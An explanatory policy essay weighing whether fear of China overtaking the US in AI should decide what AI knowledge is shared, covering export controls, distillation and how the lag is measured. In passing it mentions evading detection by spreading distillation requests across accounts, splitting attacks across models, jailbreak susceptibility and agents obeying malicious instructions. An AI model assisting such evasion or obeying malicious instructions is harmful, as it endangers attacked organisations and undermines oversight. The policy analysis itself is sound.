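# Should fear of Chinese AI overtaking the United States decide what AI knowledge is shared?

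## What AI knowledge can be shared or withheld

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and for years researchers in the two countries easily learned from each other how to build them. They read the same papers, downloaded each other's software and often studied in the same university departments. But since 2022 the American government has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, some companies in both countries have started to publish less, and officials in Beijing have drafted limits of their own. People in Washington who favor such limits most often cite the fear that Chinese AI will overtake American AI.

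Suppose researchers at a California laboratory find a way to train an equally good model with a third less computing power. If they publish the method, engineers in Hangzhou and Beijing will read it the same day. If they withhold it, American universities won't see it either. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) carries a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind now delays "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. The newspaper relied on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). By those accounts, the aim was to give Google an edge over companies such as OpenAI, but the delay applies to Chinese laboratories as well.

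One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes how OpenAI, a competitor, built its GPT models on the network design Google had published in that paper.

### Six kinds of knowledge

AI-relevant knowledge is any knowledge that helps someone build or run an AI system or make it safe. It takes six forms, and the Californian method could reach outsiders in several of them.

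Ideas in papers are the easiest AI knowledge to share. Researchers or their employers can choose not to publish an idea, but this protects it only until someone else has it too. The American government mostly does not restrict what it calls fundamental research, meaning research intended for publication. *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (The Deep View, 2026) reports that WIRED examined more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and found that about 3 percent involved collaboration between American and Chinese institutions. Ending all such collaborations would not stop Chinese researchers from reading published American papers.

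Code is the software that prepares the training data, runs the training and serves the finished model. It contains details that papers leave out, and a company can keep it secret as long as its security holds and its staff don't leak it. Even laboratories that give away finished models tend to keep the training code private. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that Chinese developers withhold the training data, the data-processing steps and the training code when they release a model. Data is a borderline case because companies also trade in it. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) objects that American firms build training data and sell it to Chinese laboratories.

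Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without knowing how its makers produced them. The leading American developers OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers and sell access. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Barring theft, owners have almost complete control of the weights until they release them, and none afterwards. Anyone with enough computing power can then use the model however they like, including for cyber attacks, as Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Many open-weight models now come from China. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and source code. Most top American models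 stay closed, according to Chan (2026) in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee.

Model outputs are the answers, programs and other material that a model gives its users. A company can refuse a customer, but it cannot keep secret the answers it sells, so others can use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan describes campaigns that spread their requests over networks of accounts to hide their origin. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which record increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American outputs. Better policing of accounts would not stop all distillation, because a laboratory can also buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale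 (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route much harder to block. Distillation passes on only part of a model's ability. Chan thinks that it improves a model up to a point and cannot by itself explain Chinese laboratories' success. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, adds that American firms have used similar methods on one another and that the law on the practice is unclear.

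Researchers carry their skills with them, including their memory of which experiments failed and their sense of what to try next. To withhold these skills, employers can bind staff to secrecy and governments can refuse visas. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law may protect specific information but do not stop know-how from spreading when researchers change jobs. Know-how that spreads this way may not leave the United States. Qian's essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019; 87 of them still did in 2025. Refusing visas also does not withhold what researchers learned at home. The Hoover Institution's study of the researchers behind the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek stresses that China now trains leading researchers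 who never pass through the United States.

Safety knowledge covers methods for testing AI systems, for preventing accidents and misuse, and for verifying what others are doing. It can take any of the forms above, so its owners can withhold it about as well as any other paper or program. Its purpose sets it apart, but it can also help people do harm. A write-up of how testers got past a model's safeguards helps developers repair them and helps attackers repeat the method. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming that disclosure favours the defender, a habit AI researchers took from computer security. The assumption often holds for software flaws, but they argue that for AI research it depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence exists and whether outsiders would have found the same thing anyway.

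### Why chips come into it

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that people use to train and run models. Chips are not knowledge, but they limit what a rival can do with whatever it learns. A laboratory can copy a file as often as it likes, but it has to buy or rent each chip, and a government can try to stop the sale. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its compute.

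80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. The United States tries to keep this lead with export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to a foreign country or person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces an extension of the chip rules to computing power that customers rent from data centres in third countries.

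Ideas can partly make up for missing chips. Chan attributes much of the Chinese laboratories' work on efficiency to necessity, and the Californian method is the kind they would be looking for. Its effect on the gap is harder to guess. If both countries had the method, each could train one and a half times as much on the chips it owns, and the ratio between them would stay at 16 to 1. But a laboratory that had slightly too few chips to train a model with some dangerous ability might now be able to train it. Whether publication matters therefore depends on whether the concern is the gap between the two countries or China reaching a particular level.

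### Whether the fear is sound, and whether withholding would help

Arguments about China and AI often treat these two questions as one. The fear concerns frontier models, those at or near the best capability available at the time. The gap between the countries is usually measured by the lag, the number of months one country's models take to match a level of capability the other's have already reached. 80,000 Hours puts China's lag at about six and a half months. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, from an economics newsletter, gives an example of what a large lead might allow. The leading country might be able to break into the other's banks and erase people's savings, and the victim could not retaliate effectively because the attacker's better AI would also protect the attacker's systems. The same article argues that the United States is still ahead in models, compute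 and revenue.

Someone can accept all of that and still oppose a particular restriction. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* takes competition with China seriously, but argues that shutting down American open-weight releases would probably not slow China, while it would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Someone can also support a restriction without fearing that China will overtake the United States. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, cites researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Anyone who would keep a strong hacking model off the internet for that reason is worried about criminals, however far behind China is.

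### Four things a decision turns on

For any given piece of knowledge, a decision to share or withhold turns on:

1. whether the rival would get it anyway, and how soon;
2. what that delay is worth;
3. what withholding costs the side that withholds;
4. what harm follows if the rival lacks the knowledge.

In rough notation, withholding makes sense when

D × v > C + H

where D is the delay in months, v the worth of one month, C the cost to the withholder and H the harm that comes of the rival's ignorance. Nobody can fill in these numbers with much confidence, and they do not share an obvious unit. The reason to write them down is that they show where the fear of China enters. It raises v. It does nothing to D, and if D is close to zero then so is the product, however well founded the fear.

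Withholding knowledge delays a rival only until the knowledge gets out by the fastest route. DeepMind's embargo delays competitors by six months at most, and by less if one of them has the same idea or a researcher takes it to a new job. Withholding can also shorten later delays by giving the rival a reason to stop depending on what is withheld. Chan thinks that American chip controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the longer run by provoking a national effort to make chips at home.

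The value of a month's lead depends on whether the rival has the chips to use what it learns, and on what the lead is for. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, considered it high, saying that with China six to nine months behind, "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, got no clear answer, and concluded that they were assuming a larger lead is always better. On that assumption, v never falls, and there is always a case for withholding a little more.

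Restricting access to AI can do harm quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person its Mythos and Fable models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that this included foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. The order reflects the "deemed export" rule, under which American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide, including Americans (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*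 (2026). Other harms build up slowly. Chan observes that American companies have pulled back from sharing their latest findings, while university researchers lack the compute to work on the same scale.

People most easily forget the harm that a rival's ignorance can cause. Chan cites American government tests in which Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than American ones, meaning that users could more easily get around their safeguards. He also points out that an attacker can split a job between American and Chinese models so that no single company notices. Americans may therefore be at risk if a safety method never reaches Chinese developers.

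The inequality leaves out that a laboratory can publish withheld knowledge later but cannot take back what it has published. When D and v are guesses, this is a good reason to wait. It is a weaker reason for safety knowledge, because an accident during the wait may be just as hard to undo.

### Who decides

Researchers choose what to write up and whom to work for. Universities choose their students and partners, and conferences choose papers and set the terms for submitting them. Companies decide the most at the frontier, because they hold the code and weights and control access to outputs. Their choices differ and change over time. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families, released its newest flagship model without the weights.

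The American government can overrule a company on what to share, though the limits of that power are unsettled. The weights of Anthropic's models never left the country in June. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes such cases as sending access to a capability across the border. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is an open legal question whether a model's reply to someone abroad counts as an export. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether published weights are speech, which the US Constitution would protect.

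The Chinese government is weighing the same choice. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing but also for security and control, as Webster points out. On 16 October, the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for the weights, source code and training techniques of the country's strongest models. Research already in the public domain would stay exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The commerce ministry justified the proposal by saying that malicious groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure and government systems. ChinaTalk found that exporters had to register any covered transfer from the day of the announcement, before a final rule was in place, which no earlier revision of the Chinese control list had required.

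## How the American lead over China is measured

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) cites David Sacks's estimate that the American lead is six to nine months, along with a suggestion by Stanford University researchers that Chinese models had largely erased it. Sacks was describing the lead in time, whereas the Stanford researchers compared the scores of each country's best models at one moment.

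The lag in months helps show whether China is close to overtaking the United States, but it is of limited use in deciding what to share. It reflects all current leaks and restrictions together, so it does not show how long withholding one paper or model would delay Chinese laboratories.

### Lags counted in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines models' results on dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no natural unit. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The lag is the time between the first American model to reach a given score and the Chinese model that matches it. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that led the index in that time was American.

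The American government makes its own estimate. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model and the strongest Chinese one it had yet evaluated. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from school examinations. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

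p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model's chance of solving a problem is one half when its ability equals the problem's difficulty, and it rises with ability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so it can place models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests.

Every additional 200 points on this scale triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of them. DeepSeek's overall level was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

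DeepSeek's own report suggests a lag of only two months, since V4 Pro did about as well on the tests it published as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. Much of the disagreement is about which tests to count. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. V4 Pro scored far lower than GPT-5.5 on a hacking test (32 percent against 71), on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language (44 against 78), and on the semi-private part of a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2 (46 against 79).

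Critics can fairly object that outsiders could not check CAISI's private tests. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and had not published it when it reported the result, so no one outside could see whether its tasks happened to suit American models. CAISI is also part of the government of one of the two competitors. DeepSeek's hacking score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks. CAISI also gives its five subject areas equal weight, so abstract reasoning, with one test, counts as much as mathematics, with three.

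These are good reasons to treat "eight months" as approximate. But developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, which is why CAISI keeps some tests private. It also committed to its set of tests in advance, used the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The eight-month estimate deserves more trust than the two-month one, which was measured on tests the developer selected.

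The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a narrower ability, hacking, and compares open-weight models with closed ones, but the leading open-weight models are Chinese. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, adds in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that AISI used 70 tests of specific skills for this comparison. GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The lag was somewhat larger on longer exercises, in which a model has to carry an attack through many steps.

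### Turning points into months

Several of these estimates start as a gap in points, and the result depends a good deal on how one converts points into months. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by eight points on average. Epoch AI also estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing the gap by the speed gives

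8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

or anything from 6.4 to 7.3, since the eight is a rounded number. Epoch's direct count of the lag over the same period is four months. And OpenAI needed eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a step that is also worth eight points.

A direct count and a trend line give different lags for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 in Epoch's table. The first American model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by a direct count Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. GPT-5 had reached 150 on 7 August. If American scores had risen smoothly from there at 14 points a year, they would have passed 151.6 in the middle of September, and the lag would be seven months. A trend line through record-setting models tends to give the longer lag because it keeps rising between releases,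 while the best available score stays the same.

The size of the gap also depends on the day it is measured. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best American model in the table was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, a lead of 6.1 points, which converts to a little over five months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4. The same conversion then gave more than six and a half months, though Kimi K2.6's score was the same, while the direct count had changed by three days.

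Direct counting is closer to what people mean by a lag, but the result depends on which American model is used for comparison. Kimi K2.6 had beaten GPT-5 but not yet matched Gemini 3 Pro. Counting from GPT-5 gives a lag of nearly eight and a half months, while counting from Gemini 3 Pro gives five. The scores are also estimates. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If one article reports a lag of "four months" and another reports "seven months", the difference is therefore not evidence that China gained three months in between.

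### Why "2.7 percent" says little

The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7 percent by March 2026, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on the field, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This figure did the most to spread the idea that the American lead is vanishing.

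The number comes from Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. On a rating scale of this sort a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, so for 39 points the expected share of votes for the American model is

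1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Excluding ties, people would prefer Claude's answer to ByteDance's in about 56 of 100 comparisons. That is a small lead on the sort of request people bring to Arena.

The 2.7 percent gap is 39 divided by 1,464, but this percentage is meaningless because the ratings have no true zero. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any predictions, and the gap would become 1.6 percent. Subtracting 1,000 points would make it 8.4 percent. The Next Web compares the 2.7 percent with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those older figures are differences in scores on several benchmarks, so the comparison mixes two units.

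Even the 56 percent is weak evidence about the frontier. Voters can see which answer is clearer or better laid out, but they often can't tell whether a long proof is right, and many requests are easy enough for either model. CAISI scores models on whether they solve tasks, and on its scale the same Claude Opus 4.6 is 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means about three times the odds of solving a task. People who fear Chinese AI mostly worry about things like breaking into banks, which is closer to what CAISI tests.

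A percentage of tasks solved has a true zero, but it also has a ceiling. Suppose that American models score 40, 80, 97 and 99 percent on a test at seven-month intervals, and that Chinese models match each score exactly seven months later. The gap will shrink from 40 points to 17 and then to 2, even though China remains seven months behind.

*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell to 6 percent, from 9 percent in May 2026 and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the year before. In October, the state newspaper China Daily gave a headline figure of around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The percentage gap can shrink whether the time lag gets shorter or stays the same.

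### Readings since Kimi K3

The boldest claims that China has caught up followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) drew on Arena, where Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking. Axios notes that American officials and executives had until then taken comfort in estimates that the United States led by six to twelve months.

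In hacking tests, by contrast, The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models, though ahead of other open-weight ones. CAISI called its comparison preliminary. It used a single benchmark of 41 tasks about exploiting software flaws, so the margin of error was wider than for the other models. Kimi K3 may well be excellent at making websites and mediocre at hacking, so the size of the American lead may depend on which skill is tested.

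Estimates from the autumn suggest that Chinese AI still lags behind American AI. Ahmed's analysis for Tom's Hardware, dated 27 November, cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months, based on a comparison of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. On 1 December, 80,000 Hours gave a similar estimate of six and a half months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks that the gap could grow to nine months as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

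Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, changed the method behind its Intelligence Index between August and late November, so scores from the two dates are not on the same scale. In August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. In late November, Ahmed reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap went from three points to 18, but the lower Kimi score does not mean the newer model was 13 points worse. Someone could quote either gap accurately and leave readers with opposite ideas of how close the race is.

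### What the scores miss

Epoch dates a model by its public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs quickly. The two months are a personal estimate that outsiders have little means of checking, but an adjustment in that direction seems right. Using release dates also means that the measured lag can shrink for reasons unrelated to China. If American companies or officials hold back a finished model for safety tests, Chinese models will look closer to the frontier until it comes out.

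Tuning models to public tests probably makes them look better than they are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice at a remarkable number of laboratories, which buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. American laboratories do this too, so the practice doesn't inflate only Chinese scores. The same analysis accepts the GLM-5.3 model's scores as genuine but considers the model narrower than Claude Fable or GPT Sol, good at what the tests cover and weaker elsewhere.

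Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts results on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. So even on the benchmarks Moonshot chose, the best American model won about two-thirds of the comparisons.

Most capability scores also leave out cost. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI had seven models build the same online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked completely. El Financiero's Spanish version of the article, *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), lists the cost as $48.99 for Claude Fable 5, $11.91 for Kimi K3, $4.08 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max and $4.35 for GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheap model. These Chinese models were much cheaper than the American flagship, but not much cheaper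 than an American model designed to be cheap. Similarly, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with its cost ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

For a company buying AI, price can matter more than seven months of progress. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from MiniMax in Shanghai. Its founder says he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. Price matters less in determining who can do something first, since a government that wants a dangerous ability will pay for the expensive model.

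Reliability is the hardest quality to see in an average score. A model that gets each step of a job right 99 percent of the time will finish 50 steps without a mistake about 60 percent of the time, while one at 97 percent per step will do so only about 22 percent of the time. On a test of single steps, the two models look almost equal. This may partly explain why AISI found a longer lag on long attacks than on narrow skills. American models also have odd weaknesses. The Next Web, citing the Stanford index, reports that the top model reads an analogue clock correctly only about half the time.

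### Other ways of keeping score

People who argue about who is ahead often compare what goes into AI models or what results from them, rather than the models themselves. In the table below, the computing figure is from 80,000 Hours, the electricity figure is from Qian, and the rest are from the Stanford index as The Next Web reports it.

| Yardstick | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power | about 16 times China's | |
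| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Data centres | 5,427 | less than a tenth as many |
| Share of citations to AI papers | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Share of AI patent filings | part of the remaining 30.3% | 69.7% |
| Electricity generated | | about twice the American total |
| Industrial robots installed, latest period | 34,200 | 295,000 |

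Without misstating anything, someone could cite only the first four rows to show that the United States is ahead, or only the remaining rows to argue that there is cause for alarm. To judge the fear that China will overtake the United States at the frontier, it helps to ask how an increase in each measure would lead to a better model.

It is hard to see how patents lead to better models, and a count of filings does not show whether anyone uses the inventions. Papers do help improve models, and China produces 23.2 percent of the world's AI publications, but rivals can read them too, so a country gains only a little by publishing more. Paper counts are also becoming a worse guide to the frontier as leading laboratories publish less. Researchers matter more than their papers, but counting papers is a poor way to measure how many researchers a country has.

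Robots and adoption concern what a country does with AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing on things other than raw capability, and Chan lists efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world as the aims of Chinese policymakers. China could win in these areas while staying seven months behind at the frontier. The United States ranks 24th in the world for the use of generative AI, at 28.3 percent of the population, according to The Next Web, yet its laboratories have built the strongest models. Adoption can still help at the frontier, because it brings in revenue that pays for the next model. So far this favours the Americans, since China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic make, according to 80,000 Hours.

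Qian disputes that the Chinese state's extensive data collection gives China an advantage in AI. Chinese text makes up about 1.1 percent of the web, and the big Chinese apps close their content to outside collectors, so laboratories in both countries start with much the same, mostly Western, internet data. The later stages of training, in which a model practises on specialised tasks, now matter more. Qian cites an estimate that these stages used about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and will use 55 percent by late 2026. They require purpose-made exercises, which surveillance footage cannot replace. China's industry for making these exercises is young, and its laboratories still buy some.

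Electricity is a better argument for China. The Next Web reports that China's spare generating capacity has never fallen below 80 percent, and that Stanford's researchers see the neglected American grid as a possible bottleneck. Qian replies that industry uses almost two thirds of China's power and that electricity cannot replace missing chips, though cheap power helps China run less efficient ones. That seems right for now. But electricity would start to determine who could train the larger model if China solved its chip shortage, or if American companies had chips sitting unused for lack of power.

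Investment matters at the frontier mostly because it buys chips, and the 23-to-1 ratio in private investment exaggerates the difference. Private investment leaves out money that the Chinese government channels through state funds, as Stanford's researchers acknowledge. It evidently also leaves out much corporate spending in both countries. Chan reports that Alibaba alone plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is more than the $12.4 billion that the index gives for all of China. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, which still averages about $160 billion each, roughly nine times Alibaba's annual figure.

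Compute matters most directly to whether China overtakes the United States, because it limits both what a laboratory can train and how many ideas it can test. Counting data centres is a crude measure because it treats small and huge ones alike. The 16-to-1 ratio is more useful, and it can be converted into time. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that an advantage of this size should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese laboratories recover around half of it through distillation. On that estimate, China stays within about seven months partly by learning from American models, and it would have less to learn from them as it caught up.

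## What a lead in AI is supposed to be worth

A lead of about seven months justifies withholding knowledge only if those months, or any extra months withholding might add, give the United States something it needs. People who favour restrictions usually name four benefits of a lead: military and cyber power, economic strength, the power to set the rules for AI, and time to make AI safe before a rival catches up.

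Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes all four arguments. The paper, published in May, describes two possible versions of the year 2028. In one, the American government has tightened its chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so Chinese laboratories won't match a model released that year until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months and the Chinese state puts them to use faster. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would profit from the policies it recommends. That is a reason to check the paper's premises, though it does not make them false.

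Anthropic writes only that it "may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and it doesn't show how it arrived at the range. As a rough check, the Institute for Progress estimate mentioned earlier is that compute gives a 13-month lead, about half of which is lost to distillation. By that estimate, a 12-month lead would require stopping nearly all distillation, and a 24-month lead would also require a much wider gap in compute. Anthropic expects that gap to widen, citing a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

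The paper's three recommendations concern chips, distillation and the sale of American AI abroad. None would limit published research or foreign students, so someone could accept the whole paper and still oppose such limits.

### Military and cyber advantage

The military argument holds only if frontier models give abilities that matter in a conflict, a government can use them before its rival catches up, and the rival cannot defend itself in the meantime.

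Anthropic's best evidence for the first premise is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. One Chinese security analyst described a large gap between the two sides, comparing them to a swordsman and the owner of a Gatling gun.

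The Firefox example is good evidence that a few months can matter. Developers who get a strong model first can repair their software before attackers have a comparable one, and the British institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking suggests how long they have. But the lead protects only people who use the time, so a hospital that never updates its software gains nothing.

It is less clear that a better model quickly makes a stronger army. Anthropic expects governments to field new abilities in targeting or drone swarms within weeks. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies that found rapid military dominance unlikely. On that view, military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and China has the larger manufacturing base. In the newsletter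 essay *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks how a slight advantage in a frontier model is supposed to become military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter, but he accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

The most ambitious version of the military argument is that AI will give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead could do this. In their example, AI rises through numbered levels of capability, and a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 even though no single step is decisive. A country one step behind might therefore be fairly safe. A rival falling further behind could also steal the leader's model weights, or sabotage or bomb its data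 centres. They think AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models.

If AI speeds up its own development, a lag that stays the same in months can grow in capability. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a seven-month lag is about eight points. If progress became three times as fast, the same lag would be about 25 points, roughly the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no country would have the advantage. That is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't show that being far behind would be safe.

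In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) takes the threat from Chinese AI very seriously but objects to measuring it by the size of the American lead. He argues that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign on its own threatens Americans "regardless of whether an American system is better". He finds that Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to such operations, and that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. In his view, policy based on rankings makes officials complacent when the lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

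If Remler is right, it matters how the United States gets its lead. Faster American progress would widen the gap without delaying a dangerous Chinese system, although it might improve American defences. Withholding something that Chinese developers need could delay such a system. To justify a restriction on these grounds, its supporters would have to show which dangerous ability it would delay and for how long.

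### Economic advantage

The economic argument is that a lead in AI reinforces itself. The best models attract customers, and laboratories spend the revenue on chips to train better models and test more ideas. Anthropic adds that frontier models increasingly do AI research themselves, so the country with the most compute should also discover better methods faster.

By Epoch's measure, the lead has neither grown steadily nor disappeared since 2023. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that AI spreads too quickly for any lead to last. He cites figures showing that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Percentage gaps are weak evidence, as explained earlier, but he seems right that the advantage of any one model is brief. American laboratories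 have stayed ahead by repeatedly building new models, so it is unclear what "locking in" the lead would mean. Anthropic itself warns that calling the competition a race falsely implies that there is a finish line.

AI also has to be used to benefit an economy. Suppose the newest model raises output by 30 percent at firms that use it, and a model seven months older raises it by 25 percent. A country where 28 percent of firms use the newest model would gain 8.4 percent overall, while a country where 40 percent use the older one would gain 10 percent. The example shows only that a small lead can matter less than wide use, since real differences between models vary a lot by task and the older model may be unable to do some jobs.

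Anthropic concedes that China could make up for its weaker models by integrating AI into its economy and security services more quickly and selling cheap AI to the rest of the world. Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, says Beijing is trying to do roughly this. China's "AI Plus" initiative promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, research and government services. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

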